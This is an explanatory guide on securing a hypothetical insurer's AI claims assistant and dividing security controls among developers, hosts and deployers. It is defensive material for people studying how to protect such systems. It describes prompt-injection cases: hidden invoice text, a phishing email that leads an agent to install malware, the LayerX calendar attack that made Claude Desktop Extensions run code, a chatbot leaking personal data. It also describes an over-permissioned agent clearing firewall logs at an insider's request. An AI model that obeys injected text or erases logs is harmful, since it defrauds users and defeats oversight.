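# Securing AI systems with authentication and encryption, and dividing the work between developers and deployers

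## What an AI system consists of and who runs each part

An AI system consists of a trained model, the computers it runs on, the documents it can search, its users' accounts and the records it produces. The measures that secure such a system mostly predate AI. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, authorisation determines what that person or program may do, and encryption makes data unreadable without the right key. Applying these measures is more complicated because a single organisation seldom runs the whole system. A developer trains or adapts the model, a host, often a cloud company, runs the computers, and a deployer uses the model in its own work or products. One company can fill two or all three of these roles. Where the roles are separate, each organisation can secure only what it controls and has to rely on the others for the rest.

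A hypothetical insurer with 2,000 staff wants an AI assistant for its claims department. A claims handler would open a file and use the assistant to check what the policy covers, summarize the repair estimates and medical reports, and draft a reply to the customer. Later, the insurer might let the assistant update claim records or release small payments by itself.

### What there is to steal or alter

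The model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer being able to suspend their account or limit their use. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, singles out weights as particularly critical because they embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. That reasoning applies to weights the developer keeps secret. If the developer has published them, a thief gains nothing by copying them, but an intruder who overwrites the file on the insurer's server can control how the assistant behaves. Secrecy matters again if the insurer trains the published model further on its own claims, because the adapted weights can reveal some of that claims data.

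Attackers may want to read training data, which may hold customers' records or a developer's trade secrets, or to alter it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, defines data poisoning as inserting malicious data into a training set to compromise how the system performs or behaves. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Attackers may also use model inversion, which infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs, without access to the data set itself.

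A prompt is the input someone gives the model, and the output is the model's response. In an insurer's claims department, both contain injuries, addresses and bank details. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shapes every answer. If the insurer's system prompt includes the sum below which claims skip a second review, a fraudster who reads it learns to claim less than that sum. A fraudster who can edit the system prompt can change the assistant's behaviour for every claims handler.

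The connected documents are usually the largest store of sensitive material. Most business assistants search a company's files when a question arrives, rather than learning them in training. The software copies the relevant passages into the prompt and the model answers from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider who gains access to the document store can read the claims themselves. An insider may not need to break in, because if the assistant can search every file, a motor-claims handler can ask it about a colleague's medical claim. Anyone who can add a document, including every customer who sends an invoice, can get text into the model's prompt.

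Logs record who made each request, what they asked, and what the system did in response. Investigators need this evidence after a break-in, and an intruder can destroy it by deleting the logs. Logs also contain copies of the prompts and outputs, so a year of logs can be more valuable to an intruder than the live system.

Credentials are the passwords, API keys and access tokens that give access to the rest of the system. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another, and an API key is a long-lived secret string that the calling program sends to identify itself. Someone who steals the insurer's key can run up charges on its account and impersonate its software. An access token is usually short-lived and specifies what its holder may do and where, so a stolen token is less useful to a thief.

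### How the basic protections work

Authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse because a login screen seems to do both. The system authenticates a claims handler when she signs in, and authorisation is the check on whether she may see a file she asks for. A password is weak authentication because a fake login page can collect it and replay it on the real one. Phishing-resistant authentication replaces or supplements the password with a cryptographic key bound to the genuine site, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse.

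Least privilege is the authorisation rule of granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The rule matters more when software acts for people, as AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading files, sending messages or changing records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both without a stolen password and without exceeding its permissions, because those permissions are too broad.

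Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long random number, so that only a holder of the right key can restore it. In some schemes one secret key does both jobs. Others use a pair: a public key that anyone may have, and a private key that its owner never hands over. Guessing a modern key is hopeless, so attackers go after the place where an organisation keeps it or the program that uses it. (An API key, despite its name, encrypts nothing and works like a password.)

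What encryption protects depends on the state the data is in.

- Encryption at rest covers stored data. It defeats someone who takes a disk or copies a backup. It does little against a hijacked staff account, because the running system decrypts files for any account with permission.
- Encryption in transit covers data crossing a network, usually with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). It shuts out eavesdroppers along the way and ends at the receiving server, which reads the message in full.
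- Encryption in use covers data while a processor works on it. A model ordinarily needs readable text to compute an answer, so whoever administers the machine could in principle read the prompt from its memory. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory is encrypted and isolated even from the machine's operator.

Authentication and encryption do not stop prompt injection, which is text placed in what a model reads that causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. The attack works because language models receive instructions and material as one stream of text and have no dependable way to tell them apart. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email written to make the agent that monitors an inbox download malware. At the insurer, a repair invoice could include a line in white type instructing the assistant to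 describe the damage as already inspected and approved. This could happen even if the claims handler who opened the invoice had signed in properly and the file had been encrypted in transit and decrypted correctly.

Authorisation limits the damage. If the assistant can only draft text, the injected line produces a misleading summary that a careful handler may catch, but if the assistant can release payments, the line may trigger a fraudulent one. When someone with few permissions manipulates a trusted program that has many, security engineers call it a "confused deputy" problem. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's access to contracts and payments, and leaves audit logs that look legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity.

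### Three ways to get a claims assistant

The insurer can subscribe to a finished product, and its staff then sign in to a vendor's website and connect the claims files. It can write its own application that sends each prompt through a developer's API to a model running elsewhere. Or it can download published weights and run the model on its own servers. The assistant might look identical to the claims handler in all three cases, but they differ in who controls the assets, meaning who can in practice set or change their protection.

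| Asset | Finished product | Developer's API | Downloaded weights, own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developer and its host | Developer and its host | Insurer, for its own copy |
| Original training data | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| System prompt | Mostly the vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Staff prompts and outputs | Vendor and its suppliers | Insurer in its application; developer and host once sent | Insurer |
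| Connected documents | Insurer for the originals; vendor for any copies or index | Insurer; passages reach the developer inside prompts | Insurer |
| Logs | Vendor, which may let the insurer export some | Insurer for its application; developer for the API | Insurer |
| Credentials | Insurer for staff accounts; vendor for the rest | Insurer for staff accounts and the API key; developer for its own machines | Insurer |

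The first column can involve more organisations than it appears to. A vendor of claims software may rent a model through a developer's API, and that developer may rent computers from a cloud company, so a medical report passes through three organisations, only one of which has a contract with the insurer. The last column gives the insurer the most control but is less simple than it looks, because the insurer must do all the work, including patching the servers and checking that the downloaded file is the one the developer published. More control improves security only if the insurer has staff who can use it. Under every option, the insurer decides which staff have accounts and which documents the assistant may access, and no supplier can make those decisions well for it.

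### Where the recommendations come from

Three of the main guidance documents are finished, but they cover some of the insurer's options better than others. The NSA and its partners published theirs in April 2024, and it remains useful because it names specific controls, including encryption keys held in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them), phishing-resistant sign-in and a two-person rule for access to weights. The agencies wrote it for organisations that run externally developed AI on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high, and they state that it does not apply to those who only use AI systems deployed by others. It therefore covers the insurer if it runs downloaded weights, but not if it subscribes to a finished product. If the insurer builds on an API, the advice on securing APIs and keeping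 logs still applies, but the advice on storing weights does not, because the insurer has no weights to store.

ETSI takes a different approach in EN 304 223, which assigns baseline requirements by role and so is relevant wherever the model runs. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. It contains thirteen principles, arranged from design to disposal. Among other things, it requires organisations to keep a full inventory of their AI assets and how those assets connect. The standard is less specific than the NSA guidance. Under it, weights that could be confidential need "proportionate protections", but it does not specify what those are.

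The agent guidance is the newest of the three. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May on behalf of six agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It deals mainly with agents built on language models and is meant for both those who design and develop such systems and those who deploy and operate them. The agencies advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which should concern the insurer. An assistant that summarises a file on request is barely an agent, but one that reads medical reports and releases payments is an agent doing sensitive work, and on a literal reading the agencies advise against it.

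The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects, and neither has produced a finished document. The first would use overlays to adapt SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to AI. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them for a particular technology, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST plans one overlay each for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. As of its last update on 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive models from January 2026. It did not yet have an outline of the overlay that would fit the insurer's assistant.

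The second project, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that covers three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns the security controls on the insurer's assistant. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST received more than 1,400, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first of three working sessions that spring. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) shows an initial public draft before the final version and leaves open whether there will be a second draft. The insurer can take ideas from these papers, but it would be unwise to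 write them into a contract as a standard to meet.

NIST is also revising its vocabulary of attacks. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. NIST released the draft, which focuses on attacks against agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

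"Super Intelligence" in some of these titles is another name for artificial intelligence. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order that President Trump issued on 29 September. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that it requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including a program that sorts job applications.

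For anyone looking up the guidance, mostly the labels have changed. NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS but left its earlier documents unchanged, so the project appears under both names, and finding the NIST material means searching for both. Giella found agencies mixing the two terms on a single page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

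## Deciding which organisation is responsible for each control

Cloud providers already share responsibility for security with their customers. The provider secures the service, and the customer secures its own use of it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies this division to a platform for AI agents, where AWS is responsible for the infrastructure that runs the service. For a finished product that uses AI agents to test software for security holes, AWS also takes responsibility for the AI models and the agents.

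Some duties stay with the customer whichever service it buys. Microsoft lists four: data, endpoints (the laptops and phones that staff use), accounts and access management. If a claims handler leaves the insurer and her account stays open for three months, the insurer is at fault, even if another company runs every server involved.

The rule needs a clear boundary between a service and its use, which AI blurs. A storage service stores every file the same way, whatever it contains, but a language model's output depends on what the text means. For example, a claimant submits a repair invoice containing a hidden instruction, the insurer's application puts the text in the prompt, and the developer's model follows the instruction. The developer can blame the insurer for giving the model hostile text, and the insurer can reply that a sound model would have ignored it.

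The cloud rule is also designed for two parties, but a finished product can involve a vendor, a developer and a host. The vendor is a provider in its contract with the insurer and a customer in its contract with the developer.

A third difficulty is that the service can change after the customer has tested it. A developer can replace the model behind an API overnight, and the insurer's test results then apply to a model it no longer uses. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again, and offer preview access and versioned APIs to help deployers prepare. A developer can skip these recommendations and still meet the standard.

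### Dividing the work by layer or by role

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer holds the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The application layer is the software that builds prompts, searches documents and connects the model to other programs. The usage layer covers the people who use the system, their accounts and their data. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may let the customer control some settings.

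Who performs the tasks depends on the product. Cloud companies sell finished applications (software as a service, or SaaS), components for customers to build on (platform as a service, or PaaS) and rented computers (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS). The finished product the insurer is considering is SaaS, and the API option is close to PaaS. If the insurer downloaded the weights, it would be using IaaS to run them on rented machines but would have no cloud provider if it ran them on its own servers.

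According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft runs the full application stack for Copilot, its ready-made assistant, including the safety systems and plugins. Customers who build on Microsoft's platform are responsible for the design of their applications, and they share responsibility with Microsoft for model design, tuning and integration. Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust* puts user training, identity and access, and data governance in the usage layer. Customers remain responsible for identity and access management even when they buy Copilot.

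Microsoft advises organisations to "configure before customize", which means starting with a finished product, moving to a platform if the product cannot do the job, and building custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft sells the finished product and so benefits from this advice, but it is still reasonable for an insurer with few security engineers.

Microsoft's scheme is weakest on prompt injection. The company's general page on cloud responsibility makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks", with no exception for finished products. A Copilot customer would therefore be accountable for a control it can only partly operate. It can restrict which files the assistant reaches, but Microsoft operates the safety systems that inspect the prompts.

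ETSI assigns duties to roles, and one organisation can hold several. A "Developer" creates or adapts a model or system, and a "System Operator" deploys one. A "Data Custodian" controls permissions for the data the system uses and maintains that data's integrity. The insurer is a System Operator under all three options and a Data Custodian for its claims files. If it writes its own application or trains a downloaded model further, it also becomes a Developer and takes on the Developer's duties for what it built.

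ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table lists the main duties related to access, encryption and responding to attacks, with "must" in place of "shall".

| Control | Developer | Deployer (ETSI's "System Operator") |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's permissions on other systems | Must limit them to what the system needs to function, and assess the risk | The same duty |
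| Access to APIs, models and data | Must review its access controls and choose suitable measures | The same duty |
| Attacks through an API offered to customers | Must apply controls, such as limits on the rate of requests | No separate duty |
| Authenticity of model files | Must publish hashes, the digital fingerprints of the files | Must have processes to authenticate its assets |
| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Must tell the deployer | Must tell its users |
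| Security testing | Must test before release | Must test before deployment, with the developer's support |
| Security updates | Must supply them where possible and notify the deployer | Must deliver them to users |
| Records of system and user actions | Must keep an audit trail for models, data sets and prompts | Must log actions; should analyse the logs |
| Reports of flaws | Must publish a disclosure policy | The same duty |
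| Incidents | Must write, test and maintain response and recovery plans | The same duty |

The duty to disclose unresolved threats is particularly useful to a deployer. A developer that knows its model can be made to follow instructions hidden in documents must say so, and the insurer can then deny the assistant access to payments. Data Custodians have the narrower duty of ensuring that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. ETSI also recommends that developers verify they have built in the security controls a custodian specified.

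The ETSI standard doesn't define a separate role for the host. It mentions cloud operators mainly when recommending that developers and deployers sign contracts with them to support compliance. An insurer relying on the standard alone would therefore find no list of the host's obligations.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) covers hosts and several other suppliers. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that works as an open project of the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Unlike the older three-layer schemes, it has a place for the rules of a regulated industry and separates model training from the platform that runs the model. Eight kinds of organisation or team, which CoSAI calls personas, carry out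 the work.

In CoSAI's tables, the party that does a task is "responsible" and the party that must answer for it is "accountable". For identity and access management, the organisation using the system is accountable and the cloud or platform provider is responsible. The application developer and the supplier of the agent platform give support, and the model provider is "not involved". A model provider that sells access through its own API also counts as a platform provider, so "not involved" describes only its work in training models. The insurer is therefore accountable for who can open a claims file, even when another company's software checks the sign-in.

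CoSAI also assigns accountability differently as an agent gains autonomy. It defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where the system only supplies information, to L5, where the system makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards.

- At L0 and L1 a person starts every action, and the user or the user's organisation is accountable for what happens.
- At L2 a person approves the agent's plan, and at L3 a person watches while the agent acts within set limits. The application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour, because it has to build the approval step or enforce the limits.
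- At L4 people handle only the exceptions. Here and at L5 the application developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform.

Even at the top levels, the organisation using the agent remains accountable for setting its boundaries and for its policies on escalation and intervention.

The claims assistant would move up this scale from L0 or L1 when it summarises a file on request, to L2 when it drafts a letter for a handler to approve, and to about L4 if it releases small payments alone. The reasoning behind the shift is sound, because once nobody reviews each step, only limits built into the software can stop a bad payment. If the insurer wrote that software, though, accountability moves only from its claims department to its programmers. If it bought the product, it could appear to avoid accountability by taking its staff out of the process. But the insurer still chose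 to let the assistant pay claims, and someone there needs to be responsible for that decision.

### Whether one organisation can answer for each control

CoSAI's central principle is that "exactly one accountable party" should answer for each component or activity, but its main table does not follow this principle. The table covers the five layers for each of four types of product, which are the three cloud types and a platform for agents. CoSAI marks all twenty combinations as "provider-managed" on the provider's side, but on the customer's side it marks eleven of them as "shared" and seven as "customer-owned".

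Seven combinations are therefore labelled both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", including all five layers on rented infrastructure. These labels contradict each other, because CoSAI defines "customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the controls.

CoSAI's more detailed tables suggest that things went wrong because no single party can be accountable for the whole platform layer on rented infrastructure. The customer runs the operating system, the software that serves the model, and the monitoring, while the provider runs the computers, storage and networks. Each of these parts can have one accountable party.

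The tables that list components follow the principle more closely, and each of their seventeen rows names exactly one accountable party. Some of these assignments are still doubtful because the tables are the same for every product. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. That may suit a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service. But if the insurer fine-tunes downloaded weights on its own claims, the original developer does not know about it and can hardly be accountable for it.

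CoSAI does not always follow this principle. Its list of who should supply evidence names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. For applications built on a platform, CoSAI marks responsibility for the documents copied into a prompt as "shared". The joint accountability for highly autonomous agents is another exception.

ETSI gives developers and deployers the same duty to limit an AI system's permissions. This makes sense because both can be at fault. If a vendor's product requests access to every mailbox and an insurer using it grants that access, each company has made a mistake. But the shared duty leaves unclear which company must remove the permission.

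CoSAI's principle is therefore most useful as a test of whether a task is small enough to assign. "Access management" is too large, since it includes deciding who needs an account, offering a secure way to sign in, requiring staff to use it, and closing the accounts of people who leave. Each of those tasks can have one owner. When two companies insist that they share a control, it is probably because nobody has divided it into separate tasks yet.

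### A chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI gives the example of a customer-facing chatbot connected to a database. A prompt injection gets past the chatbot's guardrails, the rules and filters that constrain its behaviour, and the chatbot exposes personal data. CoSAI assigns different controls to the model provider, the platform provider, the application developer and the organisation that deployed the chatbot. Tracing the attack step by step shows how much each control could have helped prevent or limit the exposure.

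The attack begins when the model obeys the injected text. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the base model's susceptibility to injection, and for recording known weaknesses in the model card, a document that describes the model and its limits. The duty to record weaknesses is easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether the model card mentioned the weakness. A successful attack does not prove negligence, since no developer can yet promise a model that always resists injection.

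CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for guardrails and for input validation, which checks incoming text before it reaches the model. These filters reduce the number of successful attacks but do not stop them all, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction until a filter misses it. CoSAI's component tables also leave some doubt about who is responsible for a program that screens a chatbot's replies. It could count as "content filtering and moderation", for which the model provider is accountable, or as "application safety systems", for which the application developer is accountable.

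Access to the data matters most. If the chatbot signs in to the database with one account that can read every customer's record, a successful injection can expose all of those records. If the application instead passes on the identity of the customer who is chatting, and the database returns only that customer's record, the same injection reveals nothing that the customer could not already see.

CoSAI makes the deployer responsible for classifying the data and defining what the chatbot may access, and the application developer responsible for building controls that enforce those limits. If the deployer specified "the customer's own record only" and the developer used the account that can read every customer's record, the developer is at fault. If the deployer approved access to the whole table, the deployer is at fault. If neither company put the limits in writing, each can claim that the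 other was responsible for setting them.

The platform provider is accountable for isolating its customers' processes from one another. In this case, isolation would not have protected the exposed records, because they left through a connection the chatbot had permission to use. But it could have stopped the attacker from then reaching another company's chatbot on the same machines.

The deployer is also accountable for its incident response procedures. In its account of the case, CoSAI does not say who should notice the leak, and a response cannot start until somebody does. ETSI requires deployers to log system and user actions, which partly fills this gap, but it only recommends that they analyse the logs.

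According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), after an AI incident the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model. Assigning each control separately makes it harder to shift blame this way, because several organisations can have failed at once and each must fix its own failure. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to the law and to contracts.

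In the same case, Microsoft's general rule makes the customer accountable for mitigating the injection, while ETSI requires both developers and deployers to ensure the system can withstand adversarial attacks. CoSAI's division is the most practical of the three for an investigator, because it connects each organisation to something it could have changed.

### Whether developers or deployers should carry more

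These schemes mostly describe who controls what at present and don't settle who should. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and the NSA argue in *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) that developers should take on more of the responsibility. They apply the principle of "secure by design" to AI, under which the maker of a product takes ownership of its customers' security rather than leaving them to make the product safe.

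The argument for making developers responsible for a model's weaknesses is that they know how they trained it and which attacks succeeded in testing, whereas deployers see only its inputs and outputs. A developer can also fix a flaw once for all its customers. If a thousand deployers each have to build a filter for the same flaw, many will build a poor one and some will not build one. Developers also have more reason to fix a weakness before release if they are responsible for it.

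A developer cannot know whether an insurer's motor-claims handler should see a medical report. NHI Management Group, an industry site about the identities of software and AI agents, argues that a cloud provider can secure the infrastructure but cannot decide whether an agent should read mail or trigger a payment. It concludes that the business owns the risk when the agent behaves unexpectedly. The premise is right, but the conclusion goes too far, because the insurer does not cause every failure. It causes the problem if it gives the agent too much access, but not if the vendor's software ignores a limit the insurer has set.

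People outside the arrangement tend to hold the deployer responsible in any case. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot told a customer something that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline refused to honour what the chatbot had said, the customer sued, and the airline had to pay him $812.02. This was not a security failure, but a policyholder whose medical report leaks will also complain to the insurer first.

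The dispute is sharpest over flaws that outsiders report. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* says that AI vendors "almost universally" told one company's researchers that the flaws they found were not the vendors' problem. By this account, the vendors took responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, user error and browser security as out of scope. The writer names no vendor, does not say how many reports were rejected, and works for the security company that reported the flaws. Security companies gain customers when buyers conclude that AI vendors will not protect them.

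Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* gives more detail about one rejected report, from February 2026, by the browser security company LayerX. Claude Desktop Extensions connect Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to other programs on a user's computer. According to LayerX, the extensions run with the user's full privileges and without a sandbox, which would restrict what they can access.

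LayerX researchers put instructions in a calendar event, then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the event and ran the attacker's code. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 10, the maximum score, and counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks the product is designed to resist. It said users choose which extensions to install and what permissions to grant. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who has installed these tools and allowed them to run without asking first.

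The danger comes from combining tools, which users approve one at a time. A calendar reader looks harmless, and a program that runs commands may be useful to a programmer, but together they let anyone who can send an invitation run code on the computer. Although the user gave permission, as Anthropic rightly says, the developer is much better placed to foresee this danger. The developer can require confirmation whenever outside text is about to trigger a powerful tool. The user is better placed to decide whether a work computer needs the command tool at all.

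Several developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and their published rules contradict the complaint that vendors reject such reports almost universally. OpenAI (2026) opened a programme on 25 March that covers prompt injection if it makes a victim's agent leak data or take a harmful action. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the most serious category in Google's programme is an attack that changes a victim's account or data. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products, and its staff admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear".

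These companies commonly exclude jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. OpenAI leaves them to occasional private programmes. A published version of Anthropic's policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code, excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes, and gives a separate email address for reporting those. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, and that it is hard to tell whether two researchers have found the same one.

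That exclusion matters little to the insurer, which is mainly worried about text from a stranger making its own assistant act against it. OpenAI's threshold matters more, because an attack must succeed at least half the time to qualify. An injection that works once in five attempts would not qualify, yet a fraudster who sent a hundred invoices could expect about twenty successes. A bounty's scope shows which flaws a company will pay for but doesn't determine which it must repair, so the insurer should ask a supplier about both. ETSI requires a disclosure policy but does not say which flaws it must cover.

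The case for giving developers more responsibility is strongest where one fix works for every deployer, as with safe defaults, patches and honest disclosure of weaknesses, and weakest where the right setting depends on the deployer's business. Prompt injection needs work from both, because developers can make attacks rarer and deployers can limit what a successful attack achieves.

### Assigning the controls for the claims assistant

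CoSAI suggests spending 30 days on an inventory of AI systems, a map of suppliers and a search for gaps, followed by 90 days of changing contracts, documenting controls and rehearsing incidents. An insurer with one assistant could use a shorter procedure:

1. List the controls as actions, such as "close the accounts of leavers", and avoid broad headings such as "identity".
2. For each action, find out who can carry it out today. A company that cannot change a setting should not be accountable for it, unless it can require a supplier to change it.
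3. Name one accountable organisation and then a person or team inside it. If two names seem equally right, split the action.
4. Write down what each organisation has to tell the others. The vendor needs to know which documents are off limits, for example, and the insurer needs notice before the model changes.
5. Rehearse an attack on paper. For an invoice with a hidden instruction, the insurer would ask at each step who could have stopped it and who would have noticed. A step with no name or with two names goes back to the third step.
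6. Repeat the exercise when the assistant gets a new tool, a new model or more freedom to act. CoSAI recommends quarterly reviews of an agent's autonomy level from L3 upwards.

The second step needs care with a chain of suppliers, because only the vendor can answer to the insurer for the work of its developer and host. The table below therefore lists the organisation that answers to the insurer, followed in brackets by the one that does the work, if different.

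The first column assumes a chain of vendor, developer and host, and the second assumes that the developer uses a host.

| Control | Finished product | Developer's API | Downloaded weights, own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve staff accounts and close those of leavers | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Make phishing-resistant sign-in available | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Require staff to use it | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
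| Keep the application's API key secret and replace it | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Reject stolen or expired keys at the model service | Vendor (developer) | Developer | Insurer |
| Decide which files the assistant may search | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Apply each handler's own permissions to every search | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Decide which actions the assistant may take, and up to what sum | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
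| Enforce those limits and stop for human approval | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Write the system prompt and control changes to it | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Filter prompts, retrieved documents and outputs | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Test the original model and disclose its known weaknesses | Vendor (developer) | Developer | Developer |
| Test the assistant with the insurer's own files and settings | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
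| Protect stored weights from theft and alteration | Vendor (developer) | Developer | Insurer |
| Check that the weights loaded are the genuine ones | Vendor (developer) | Developer | Insurer |
| Encrypt the prompts, document copies and logs that the application stores | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Encrypt whatever the model service keeps | Vendor (developer) | Developer | Insurer |
| Accept only encrypted connections to the model | Vendor (developer) | Developer | Insurer |
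| Isolate the model's memory from other users of the machine | Vendor (host) | Developer (host) | Insurer |
| Patch the software that runs the model | Vendor (developer) | Developer | Insurer |
| Record what users and the assistant do | Vendor | Insurer | Insurer |
| Review those records for misuse | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Suspend the assistant and lead the insurer's response to a breach | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

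The insurer is responsible for 7 of the 23 controls if it uses a finished product, 15 if it uses an API and 22 if it downloads the weights. Some controls are harder than others, so these counts are only a rough guide to the work involved. The seven controls that are the insurer's responsibility in all three cases include deciding which files the assistant may search, the kind of control that mattered most in the chatbot case.

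The only line still assigned to the developer in the last column is also the least dependable. ETSI expects developers to test their models and disclose threats they cannot resolve, but it concedes that some of its provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may not know the insurer exists, so the insurer has to watch for announcements itself. ETSI also requires deployers to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

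With the finished product, the difficult lines are the eight where the vendor is responsible for work that a developer or host carries out. The insurer cannot inspect those controls or order changes to them, and can influence them only through the vendor's written promises.

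## Authenticating the people and programs that use a model

The insurer's staff have to prove who they are before they use the assistant, and the programs that call the model have to identify themselves too.

### Signing in staff

Single sign-on gives each employee one account for all the insurer's software. When a claims handler opens the assistant, it redirects her browser to the insurer's identity provider, the system that holds staff accounts. She signs in there, and the identity provider returns a digitally signed statement of who she is and which groups she belongs to. The assistant checks the signature and lets her in. The vendor never handles her password, and when she leaves the company, the insurer closes one account instead of searching through twenty products. Closing that account may not end sessions that are already open, which can last for hours, or remove accounts created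 directly on the vendor's site.

Because one stolen sign-in now opens everything, the sign-in has to be strong. Adding a six-digit code from a phone helps less than it seems to, since a fake login page can collect the code along with the password and use both within seconds. The NSA and its partners therefore recommend phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, most commonly done with a passkey. When the handler enrols, her laptop, phone or hardware key generates a pair of cryptographic keys for the insurer's sign-in site. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private one. Each later sign-in takes three steps:

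1. The site sends her browser a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to. She unlocks her device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge and the address together.
3. The site checks the signature with her public key, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and the address is its own.

The user's device holds no key for a fake site's address, so the site gets no signature. An attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier login because each login uses a new challenge.

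Attackers can still bypass the passkey by persuading the help desk to enrol a new device, choosing a weaker fallback such as a text message, or using malware to copy the session after sign-in. The insurer therefore needs a recovery procedure as strict as the sign-in. Many laptops and phones can already hold a passkey, so much of the cost comes from enrolment and dealing with lost devices. If the insurer preferred hardware keys at an illustrative $30 each, two for each of its 2,000 staff would cost $120,000.

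Administrators can do more damage than claims handlers because they can change the system prompt, widen permissions and switch off logs. The NSA and its partners advise separating administrators from ordinary users and requiring multifactor authentication and a dedicated workstation for administrative work. An administrator would read email with an ordinary account on an ordinary laptop, and do administrative work with a second account on a computer that has no email or general web browsing. If she opened a malicious attachment on the laptop, the attacker would find no administrator session there to steal.

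Once people have signed in, the insurer has to decide what each may see. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job, so every motor-claims handler can open motor claims. Attribute-based access control applies rules to facts about the person, the file and the request. A rule might let a handler open a claim only if it is in her region, her team is working on it and she is using a company laptop. The agencies prefer attribute-based control where feasible.

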